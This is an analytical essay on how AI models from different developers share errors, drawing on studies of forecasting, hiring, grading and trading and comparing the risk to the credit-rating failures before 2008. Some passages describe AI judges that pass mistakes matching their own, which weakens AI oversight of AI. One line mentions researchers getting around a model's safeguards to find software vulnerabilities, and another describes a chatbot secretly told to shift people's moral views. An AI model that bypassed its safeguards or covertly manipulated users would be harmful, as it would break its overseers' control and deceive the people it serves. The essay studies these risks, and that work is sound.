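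The losses in their worked examples are small. In one with three firms, a firm's average hire is worth 0.551 if all three use the algorithm and 0.552 if none does. In another, two firms lose about 4%. An algorithm much more accurate than the firms does no harm, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring model and concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

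These results describe conditions without unexpected shocks, but the mortgage ratings failed in a shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote of that case that "the converging methods of credit assessment failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed". The theorem doesn't show how bad such a failure would be with AI models, because that depends on how closely their errors match, which has to be measured.

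### Three forecasters that count as little more than one

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model gave a probability, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. By the formula for averaging correlated estimates, the three models count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points.

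The questions had already been settled, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training. Removing the 27% of questions on which all three models were suspiciously confident and correct raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

But some of that correlation comes from bad luck. If two forecasters both give a 50% chance of heads on a hundred coin tosses, their errors match perfectly, although neither has made a mistake. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts allow a rough adjustment for this. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If all of the crowd's error was unavoidable, the correlation between the models' remaining errors is about 0.5, and the three models count as about 1.5 independent ones. The crowd surely made some avoidable mistakes, so the true correlation is probably between 0.5 and 0.77.

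These models are old, and AI forecasting has since improved a lot. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the ten best forecasting bots trailed ten professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, a statistical tie. The organization that runs the benchmark ForecastBench also concluded in July 2026 that AI models had likely caught up with the best human forecasters. But a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's contest scored 12 points below the professionals. Many of the extra bots were weaker forecasters, so the result doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from correlated errors.

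### More capable models, more similar mistakes

Better models make fewer mistakes, but several studies suggest that their remaining mistakes are more alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared what was left. Models that scored higher on general tests were more correlated with one another, and coming from the same company made no detectable difference. The shared part accounted for about half of one model's variance.

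That leftover behavior isn't always an error, since a trader may have good reason to respond to a price trend. Seven models are also a small sample for establishing a trend, but two larger studies from 2025 suggest the same pattern.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. This agreement was higher between more accurate models, even after allowing for their size and developer.

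Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. They adjusted for the agreement that accurate models would show by chance and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Exam questions can exaggerate how often models share errors. If the answer key were wrong, good models that all gave the right answer would be counted as making the same mistake. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues note, and better models may all choose the most plausible one. That would be a real problem for users, though, because a plausible mistake is harder to catch.

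Using models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors only a little. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found a correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found no detectable difference between models of the same family and others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for their variety gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than other groups of similar capability, but the difference could have been due to chance.

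AI models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### Asking several models

An institution might ask several models and use the majority answer, much as investors looked for a second rating. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this with 15 models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The vote also included weaker models, which could have lowered its accuracy even if their errors had been independent.

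Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that a majority vote among three models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best of the three. When Chen instead combined models of similar accuracy, a varied group beat repeated answers from the single best model by a modest 2.7 percentage points on average.

The table shows how little independent information extra models add. The last column gives the upper limit on the effective number of models, which is 1 divided by the correlation. The studies measured errors in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

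| Source | Task | Average correlation | Most that any number of models could count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | Rating job applicants | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Numerical estimates | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Questions about images | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| Ross and colleagues | Trading | 0.48 | 2.1 |
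| Chen | Mixed exam questions | 0.46 | 2.2 |

### When every model fails

The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In a quarter of cases all three are wrong, and in each of the other three quarters, a different model is the only one wrong. Any two models are then both wrong in a quarter of cases, as they would be if their errors were independent, so every pair has a correlation of zero. But all three fail together twice as often as three independent models would, since independent models would all be wrong in only an eighth of cases.

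Chen examined whether 67 AI models from 21 providers fail on the same problems. Of 330 mathematics problems, 17 (5.2%) defeated all 67 models. Chen also estimated this rate from the correlations between pairs of models, using a copula, the kind of method that the rating agencies used to simulate defaults. The estimate was only about 2%. Chen points out that models of CDOs had a similar weakness. A method based on pairs can miss a common cause that makes everything fail at once, such as a nationwide fall in house prices or a problem that no current model can solve.

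Because there were only 17 failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The format of the questions also mattered. When Chen gave the models 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10. With options to choose from, some model in a large group will often guess correctly. Institutions mostly ask open questions, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often models fail together.

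However, models that fail on the same question don't always produce correlated judgment. If 67 models give 67 different wrong answers to an open question, the institutions that follow them will make different errors. Chen's measure counts this case the same as 67 identical wrong answers.

### What correlation costs in a hiring market

Kim and colleagues also tested the hiring theory by having 20 models rate real résumés against job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms hiring for similar jobs, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, 75% would get none, because every firm would interview the same quarter.

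In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and had to try other candidates if its first choice went elsewhere. Among the AI options, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when each used one of the newest models, because those models' greater accuracy outweighed their being more correlated than a random selection. A firm that cared only about its own hires would therefore have had good reason to choose a new model, even if that made its mistakes more like other firms' mistakes.

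### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, because human grading is slow and expensive. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

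Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges grade 39 models' written answers without an answer key. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. All nine judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

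Shared errors are a problem for using AI to oversee AI, because a checker is least useful where it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar problem in groups of AI agents, which may reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently.

Goel and colleagues also found that when a weaker model labeled the examples used to train a stronger one, the stronger model improved more if the two had made different mistakes beforehand.

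### When the models read the same thing

Models can also err together because they have the same information, as the AI traders in Ross and colleagues' simulated markets did when they all received the same misleading commentary. With neutral commentary, every trade the AI models made pushed the price in the right direction. With misleading commentary, the proportion of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42%, worse than chance, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest of the three on general tests.

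The experiment may overstate how easily commentary misleads the models. The commentary included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate of value, so the result partly measures how well the models follow instructions. Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture would have done better. But the same commentary misled all three models, which suggests that mixing them would have offered limited protection.

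### Whether people follow the advice

Correlated models do little harm if their users ignore them. In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). Participants first read advice for or against pushing the stranger, which the researchers attributed to either ChatGPT or a "moral advisor". Only some of the advice included an argument. The table shows how many of the 1,269 people in the final sample approved of pushing the stranger.

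| Source of the advice | Approval after advice to push | Approval after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, and including an argument for it made no significant difference. People followed ChatGPT's advice even though they rated its moral authority lower than others rated the moral advisor's. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a painful choice welcome any advice that relieves them of it. Participants had nothing at stake, and the researchers had picked this dilemma partly because earlier work showed that advice on it was especially influential, so a bank's credit committee might be much harder to sway.

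The advice came from ChatGPT in December 2022, when its answers favored or opposed the sacrifice depending on how the question was worded. Such inconsistent advice would push users in different directions, while consistent advice would make their judgments more alike. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either answer, but gives every user the same one. If approval is 70% after one answer and 27% after the other, and users' judgments are otherwise independent, any two users' judgments have a correlation of about 0.19. By the same formula as before, a hundred users then count as about five independent judges, even though many of them ignored the advice.

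The effects of a conversation can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale and then discussed them with chatbots. One chatbot had secret instructions to argue for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint, and for strictness if it was below. Among 26 people with ratings on both sides of the midpoint, the harsh ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after two weeks, and the mild ones rose from 3.2 to 4.7. The participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one that did not discuss morality.

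The gap between harsh and mild ratings therefore shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3, but the chatbot had instructions to narrow it. Extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle when people rate something twice. The comparison ratings started near the middle, so they would not have shown this drift, although Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled it out as the explanation. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can move people's moral views when someone tells it to, but much weaker evidence that ordinary AI advice makes people agree with one another.

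### Whether forecasters have started to copy the models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looks for an effect outside the laboratory, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward what the AI models later predicted, but they also moved toward the truth. After adjusting for this, the paper detects no influence from the models (p = 0.36).

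The test could easily have missed a real effect, since it had only a 23% chance of detecting one as large as its own estimate. It also compared forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch with the first ones after February 1, 2023, when few forecasters can have made a habit of consulting it. The study found no fall in the variance of the crowd's forecasts, but it measured variance across questions, which can't show whether individual forecasters had begun to agree with one another.

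Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, because the crowd's average squared error was about half that of the best of the three models. The best bots now roughly match professionals, so forecasters have more reason to follow them. A null result from early 2023 is therefore a poor guide to what forecasters do today.

The models and the crowd already had similar biases before ChatGPT launched. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* sorts the questions into five subjects and compares how far the models and the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" in each. For questions settled before the launch, the correlation between the two was 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated it by about 25 percentage points. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, but only 60 later questions were available and the change could have been due to chance.

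With only five subjects, even the 0.87 is uncertain. It most likely arose because the models learned these biases from human writing. An AI adviser might therefore be most persuasive when it repeats a mistake its users already believe, and consulting a second model might only make them more confident in it. A model trained on what people wrote about American housing in 2005 could well have given assessments as optimistic as those of Lehman's analysts.

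## Where the comparison with a shared AI adviser holds and where it breaks

### Who has made the comparison

Since Gensler and Bailey's warning in 2020, several financial authorities have publicly expressed concern about shared AI models. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Bank of England committee that monitors risks to the British financial system warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. The press report *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* quotes the committee's comparison with 2008, when "a debt bubble was fuelled by the collective mispricing of risk". The quotation doesn't mention the rating agencies, and it fits equally well with Foote and colleagues' view that everyone expected house prices to rise.

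A commentary from Future Nexus points out that firms valued and rated mortgage securities with models built on an unusually benign history of house prices and defaults. It adds that those models did not cause the crisis by themselves, and the evidence suggests the same is true of ratings.

The Financial Stability Board warned in October 2025 that herd-like behavior could result if too many institutions used the same AI models and specialized hardware, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Financial Watchdogs to Ramp Up Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Danielsson (2026), in London School of Economics lecture slides titled *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the argument to the authorities, who he expects will end up using the same few models as the firms they supervise.

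All of these are warnings about what could happen. Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though it was watching for herding. The Bank has since become more worried, but AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* shows that its later concern was mainly about cyberattacks and operational failures. The ESRB advisers ranked model uniformity third in importance among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk, after the difficulty of monitoring AI and the small number of providers.

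### What the two cases have in common

An investor who saw AAA from both Moody's and S&P in 2006 seemed to have two independent opinions, but the agencies shared many of the same errors. AI models' errors also overlap, and AI users may find the problem harder to notice. The buyer of a CDO could see which agencies had rated it, whereas a bank's credit software, a law firm's research tool and a ministry's drafting assistant can run on the same model under different brand names. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that when a sector builds its services on a handful of outside models, no single firm can see the shared dependency from its own position or remove it with its own controls.

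The Bank of England's committee thought freely available models might keep the market from becoming too concentrated. Danielsson is less hopeful, because developers train those models on much the same data. Both could be right, since a market can have many suppliers whose products make the same mistakes.

The rating agencies have also begun to use AI. According to *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* (2026), a platform owned by S&P Global generates credit summaries that human analysts use as first drafts. A bank that asks a similar model to check an S&P rating might therefore be comparing two opinions with a common origin.

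First drafts matter because later checks tend to start from them. At UBS, an early decision to treat super senior CDOs like any other AAA bond affected nearly every control that followed. AI could have the same effect in ordinary lending. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that AI agents at the bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. If a draft leaves out a lawsuit against the borrower, the analyst who edits it, the committee that approves the loan and the auditor who later samples the file may all read a document that doesn't mention the lawsuit.

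The people in that chain are supposed to use their own judgment, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, see a clear risk that they will come to rubber-stamp the AI's suggestions. Users also often don't know where a model is weak. Its developer may know its common failures without knowing how a bank will use it, and the bank may never hear about those failures. In a 2024 survey cited by the Bank of England, about half of the responding financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

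*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a student essay on risk management, cites a preprint in which about 80% of 1,372 participants followed an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Their confidence rose in both cases.

The evidence that people lose skills they no longer use is thinner. Hatmi cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI improved the quality of work by 40% on tasks it was good at, but reduced performance by 19 percentage points on a task outside its range. That shows consultants trusting AI too much, but they might have done the task as well as ever without it. In Hatmi's own simulation, employees' skill falls by about a sixth over five years, but this follows from an assumed rate of decline. The gaps in UBS's loan data by 2007 are a better reason to worry. A ministry that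 stopped writing its own legal opinions could likewise lose the lawyers who wrote them and the recent opinions that new lawyers learn from.

Danielsson expects supervisors to end up sharing the banks' AI models, much as they shared the banks' ratings before 2008. Few authorities can build a frontier model, so they must choose between weaker models they can run themselves and the products banks already buy. He names the Bank of Korea, which runs its own platform on a Korean model, as the exception. An authority is supposed to combine information from many firms and find dangers that no single firm can see. If its model misses the same danger as the firms' models, combining the firms' information won't reveal it.

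Danielsson also says that authorities are adopting AI slowly and have data nobody else has, so for now this is more a forecast than a description of bank supervision. The overlap is more direct when regulators are supervising an AI model. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own, which matters for a regulator who asks one model whether another is safe.

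### A ministry, a court and an auditor

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether the law lets it stop certain people's benefits. Anyone who loses them can go to court, and a public auditor later checks whether the ministry applied the law correctly. The three institutions are separate so that each can catch the others' mistakes. Now suppose all three ask an AI model the same question about each case and follow its answer.

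Suppose the ministry decides 10,000 cases, the court and the auditor review all of them, and each institution's model is wrong in 10% of cases. If the models' errors are independent, the ministry makes 1,000 wrong decisions, the court repeats 100 of them, and the auditor accepts 10 of those 100. If all three use the same model and get the same answers, all 1,000 wrong decisions pass both checks.

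Similar models fall in between. If the three models give the same answer in half of the cases because of what they share, and err independently in the other half, their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

| Models' errors | Wrong decisions that all three accept | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 10 | 0.14% |
| Half shared | 505 | 5.8% |
| Identical | 1,000 | 10% |

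Someone who treats the three answers as separate opinions would expect a unanimous answer to be wrong about once in 730 cases, but with half-shared errors it is wrong about once in 17. Unanimity is still better evidence than a single answer, but much weaker than that person would assume.

The official record could make matters worse by omitting which model each institution consulted. The court might note that the ministry's decision was well reasoned, and the auditor might note that the court upheld it. Danielsson warns that when every institution gives the same account, people take the agreement as evidence.

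Courts have a protection that the mortgage market mostly lacked. The person who lost the benefits has a strong reason to find the mistake, and a judge has to hear their argument, while nobody argued against an AAA rating before each sale. The three institutions may also look at different evidence or ask different questions. But if the claimant prepares the appeal with a similar model that overlooks the winning argument, the judge may never hear it.

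### Who pays, who sees the answer and who must follow it

Several differences between ratings and AI advice make shared errors less likely or less harmful, and others do the opposite.

| Feature | Credit ratings before 2008 | Shared AI adviser | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The seller of the bond | Usually the user | Safer, unless users want a particular answer |
| Form of the answer | One public letter | Private answers, tailored to each user | More varied errors, but harder to find |
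| Legal force | Rules and contracts relied on ratings | Few comparable rules or contracts | Safer |
| Range of subjects | Debt | Almost anything | More dangerous |
| Ease of questioning | Little beyond the agency's published reasons | Users can ask for reasons and vary the facts | Safer, if users do it |
| Test against events | The bond pays or defaults | Often none for moral questions | More dangerous |

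Most institutions pay for their own AI advice, which avoids the issuer-pays conflict. But users can also want a particular answer, as some insurers did when inflated bond ratings let them hold less capital. A minister who has already decided to buy a new computer system may prefer an assistant that recommends it. A developer that competes for such customers could have a reason to make its model agreeable.

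Questions about AI itself raise a conflict of interest closer to the one in credit ratings. If a government asks a model how strictly to regulate AI companies, the company that built the model has a stake in the answer, much as an issuer had a stake in the rating of its bond. The conflict exists even if the company has done nothing to influence the answer.

Everyone who looked up an AAA rating saw the same rating, while two users of one AI model may get different answers. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) considers models that a developer trains and many lenders then use to predict defaults. Sharing such a model could make lenders' estimates more similar, but they would still differ with each lender's data, definitions and use of the results. These differences should make AI errors less uniform than errors in ratings.

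Private answers can still be very similar. Hatmi describes an experiment in which nine people who used ChatGPT to help invent a toy all named it "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Privacy also makes a shared error harder to discover. Anyone could count how many AAA subprime bonds the agencies had downgraded, but there is no public list of the advice ministries and banks have received from AI models.

Morris and Shin's argument about public information applies less directly to private advice, because an AI user usually doesn't know what the AI has told others. But a trader who knows which model competitors use can ask it the same question and guess what they will do.

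AI advice has less legal force than ratings had, which is probably the most reassuring difference, given how much damage rules and contracts did after the downgrades. No general rule ties a bank's capital to AI advice as the 2001 rule tied it to ratings, so an institution that doubts the advice can act on its doubts. *Invisible Manipulation Channels in AI-Assisted Financial Advisory* notes that the EU's AI Act even requires human oversight of AI credit scoring, which it treats as a high-risk use. Rating triggers also have no common equivalent for AI advice, so a change in a model's answer does not by itself force anyone to sell a bond or post collateral.

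This could change. Regulators adopted ratings only after investors had come to rely on them. If most banks come to use AI in credit decisions, a supervisor might ask the others why they don't.

Automatic decisions could also have some of the effects of rating triggers. Danielsson reports that treasury departments, which manage a bank's cash, are already among the largest users of AI in banking. If similar models all respond to a shock by selling, the sales will coincide even though no contract requires them.

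Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study AI agents that act without waiting for human approval. They prove that when many agents run on one foundation model, adding more cannot reduce the risk from a shared fault below a certain floor, a result close to the one for averaging correlated estimates. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't show how high the floor is. Assuming that a review can't stop an action in time, they also show that no later check can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. Such harm differs from that in the mortgage market, where governments could repair much of the damage to banks with money.

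### Breadth, and how easily users can check

The agencies' worst mistakes were about housing, while institutions ask AI models about medicine, hiring, the law, military plans and the regulation of AI. A model that is wrong about a tax rule won't necessarily be wrong about a drug. But a more general tendency, such as trusting official statistics too readily, could affect its advice on many subjects. The people who would normally notice such errors, such as journalists and academics, may be using a similar model, whereas a journalist in 2007 could investigate mortgage bonds without relying on Moody's.

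AI advice is much easier to question than a letter grade. A user can change one fact about a case and see in seconds whether the advice changes, which a bond buyer could not do with a mortgage pool's AAA rating. The user can also ask for the strongest argument on the other side, and try the model on a thousand old cases with known answers before relying on it. A careful institution could learn far more about its adviser this way than most investors learned about the agencies.

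Reed and colleagues point out that a model can give a plausible account of its reasoning that has no necessary connection with how it reached its answer, so a good explanation doesn't prove that the advice is sound. Old cases are also limited evidence, because they mostly come from ordinary times. Danielsson calls the result "wrong-way risk", because people's trust grows while a model performs well in normal conditions, although the model has the least information about the rare events in which they will need it most.

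He also argues that people are more varied than AI models and therefore more stabilizing. The mortgage market is weak support for this, since so many people in it shared an optimism about house prices.

Institutions also have to want to check, and they have as little reason to check a model that has been right for two years as investors had to check an AAA rating. Checking an AI takes less work than checking a rating did, but even a simple test takes somebody's time and usually finds no errors.

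### Advice that no later event can test

A bond eventually pays or defaults. People still disagree about how wrong the AAA ratings were, but borrowers' payments provided evidence independent of anyone's opinion of the agencies.

Suppose a hundred hospitals ask a shared AI adviser who should get the last intensive-care bed, a patient of 30 or a patient of 70 who arrived first. The adviser recommends the younger patient. The doctors can later check its survival forecast against what happened to the patient. But no later event will show whether age should have counted, in the way that missed mortgage payments exposed errors in the credit ratings.

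People can test moral advice by checking the facts it depends on, looking for contradictions between answers, and listening to those who bear the consequences. They can also ask whether people who have thought hard about the question, and who disagree about much else, find the reasons convincing. All of these tests require further judgment, and experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues suggest that an adviser can influence that judgment too.

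This means an adviser can shift the standard by which people later judge it. Suppose 40% of doctors think age should count when they start using the adviser, and 60% think so five years later. A survey taken then would make it seem that the adviser's recommendations had matched the majority view all along. The doctors may have heard good arguments and changed their minds for the better, or they may just have got used to the recommendations, and the survey results would be the same either way. Comparing them with doctors who had never used the adviser would help, but there may be few of those left if every hospital uses it.

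For a while, ratings also affected the evidence used to judge them. Inflated ratings made mortgage lending cheaper, which probably supported house prices and helped borrowers refinance, so the ratings looked accurate for longer than they otherwise would have. But this effect had limits, and investors discovered the ratings were inflated when borrowers stopped paying. There may be no equivalent limit on how far moral advice can affect the evidence used to judge it.

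Much of the advice institutions ask for can be checked against results. Forecasts can be compared with what happened, drugs can be tested, and a bridge built on bad engineering advice may crack. The problem is largest when an institution needs advice about what it ought to do. Even then, part of the advice may be checkable. The hospitals' question mixes a moral judgment with a medical forecast, and a good record on the forecast could give people unwarranted confidence in the moral judgment.

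### When every user loses the adviser at once

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the AI model Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Some US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

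According to an analysis in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, this was the first time export controls had been enforced to control access to an AI model. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) describes what followed as a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not released its framework in October, so it was unclear even which models it covered.

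The withdrawal resembled a mass downgrade in that one outside decision affected every user on the same day, whatever they thought of the product. The reason also had little to do with how most people used it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, but a bank using the model to summarize loan files lost access too. San Diego's bonds had similarly lost their insurers' high ratings through no fault of the city. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had acted after customers were already using the models, and so caused disruption everywhere.

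But a downgrade was a revised judgment about the bonds, and it reduced the value of what investors already owned. The withdrawal gave users no new reason to doubt advice they had already received. It also triggered no sales or collateral calls, and users could turn to other models. Anthropic found in its own tests that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Few institutions can have come to depend on the model within three days of its release, so the episode was a mild test of what a withdrawal might do.

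A model that had run part of a bank's payments for two years would be much harder to replace. Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that nobody can simply turn off an AI once other systems depend on it, and that a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. The Bank of England also considers it important whether firms could move quickly to another provider. If an institution's staff had stopped doing the work themselves, it would have nothing else to fall back on.

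Dependence could also make governments reluctant to withdraw a dangerous model, especially if their own agencies used it. Similarly, insurance regulators changed their capital rules when following the new ratings would have been too expensive for insurers.

The June order may even make institutions less reliant on the same AI developers. A technology industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that customers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. If some of them choose models from other countries, institutions will rely on a wider range of developers. But they may still make similar errors, because models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes.

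### The case for a shared adviser

Independent judgment is worth protecting only if it is reasonably good. In the preprint that Hatmi cites, correct AI advice helped people more than wrong advice hurt them. By the preprint's figures, taking advice raises average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 36% of the time, and raises it by about 21 percentage points if the AI is right 90% of the time. An institution that refused such help to keep its errors different from everyone else's would make many avoidable mistakes.

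Suppose 100 courts each decide 1,000 similar cases and get 20% of them wrong, with errors that are unrelated from court to court. If they all adopt an adviser that is wrong only 10% of the time, the number of wrong decisions falls from 20,000 to 10,000. The courts could not average their opinions instead, because each case goes to only one court. But the remaining errors now fall on the same kinds of case in every court. If the adviser misreads a certain type of foreign document, people who have one will lose in all 100 courts, whereas before they would have won in most of them.

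Whether a shared adviser's greater accuracy outweighs the risk of correlated errors depends on whether errors do more harm when they happen at the same time. For banks they clearly do, because healthy banks can buy a single failed bank but not a hundred that fail in the same week. A hundred wrong diagnoses made at the same time in a hundred hospitals may be little worse than the same number spread over a year, and doctors may find it easier to correct a mistake that follows a pattern. A shared adviser that halves the number of errors could therefore be good for hospitals but bad for banks.

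In Hatmi's simulation of a 200-employee organization, adopting AI without safeguards reduces average errors by 38% but raises the worst quarterly losses by 56%. The simulation assumes that crises hit in 8% of quarters and that the AI becomes less reliable in exactly those quarters. This fairly describes what happened to mortgage ratings, but for AI it is an assumption, so the simulation shows how both effects can occur together, not how large they will be.

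Sharing an agent can also help when people compete for the same resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, testing five models in 77 scenarios. In some, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In others, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, programmers wanted their changes accepted before a deadline, or friends placed a joint order.

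The single agent did better than separate agents in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5 and a shared computing budget, it achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another. At the clinic, it booked 84% of urgent patients in time and found a new appointment for the patient they displaced, while separate agents managed both for about 71%. In joint orders and bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often. Separate agents often did nothing, overrode one another's choices or acted before reading their messages. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

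When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's separate agents not to put off urgent patients, to act on information from relatives and to finish each booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose to 95%. That was higher than the single agent's rate, although the single agent was not given those extra instructions. With the shared computing budget, teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent when they had a leader that ranked jobs by value. Separate agents can therefore get some of the benefits of central coordination without one adviser making every decision.

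The experiment also tested coordination more than judgment. The researchers knew the best outcome in each scenario, and the single agent did well largely because it could see everyone's requests. If it had misunderstood which jobs mattered, it would have made the same mistake for every user.

The agents in each team were also copies of one model, and they still coordinated badly. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows why this can happen. In one test, nine agents could complete eight jobs if they divided themselves correctly between two services. They all received the same prompt and could not see one another's choices. When they all chose the service with a recent success, they completed fewer jobs than they would have by choosing at random with the right odds. Similarly, if a hundred ministries each consulted their own copy of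 a model, the copies would share the model's errors, but none would know what the other ninety-nine ministries needed or were about to do.
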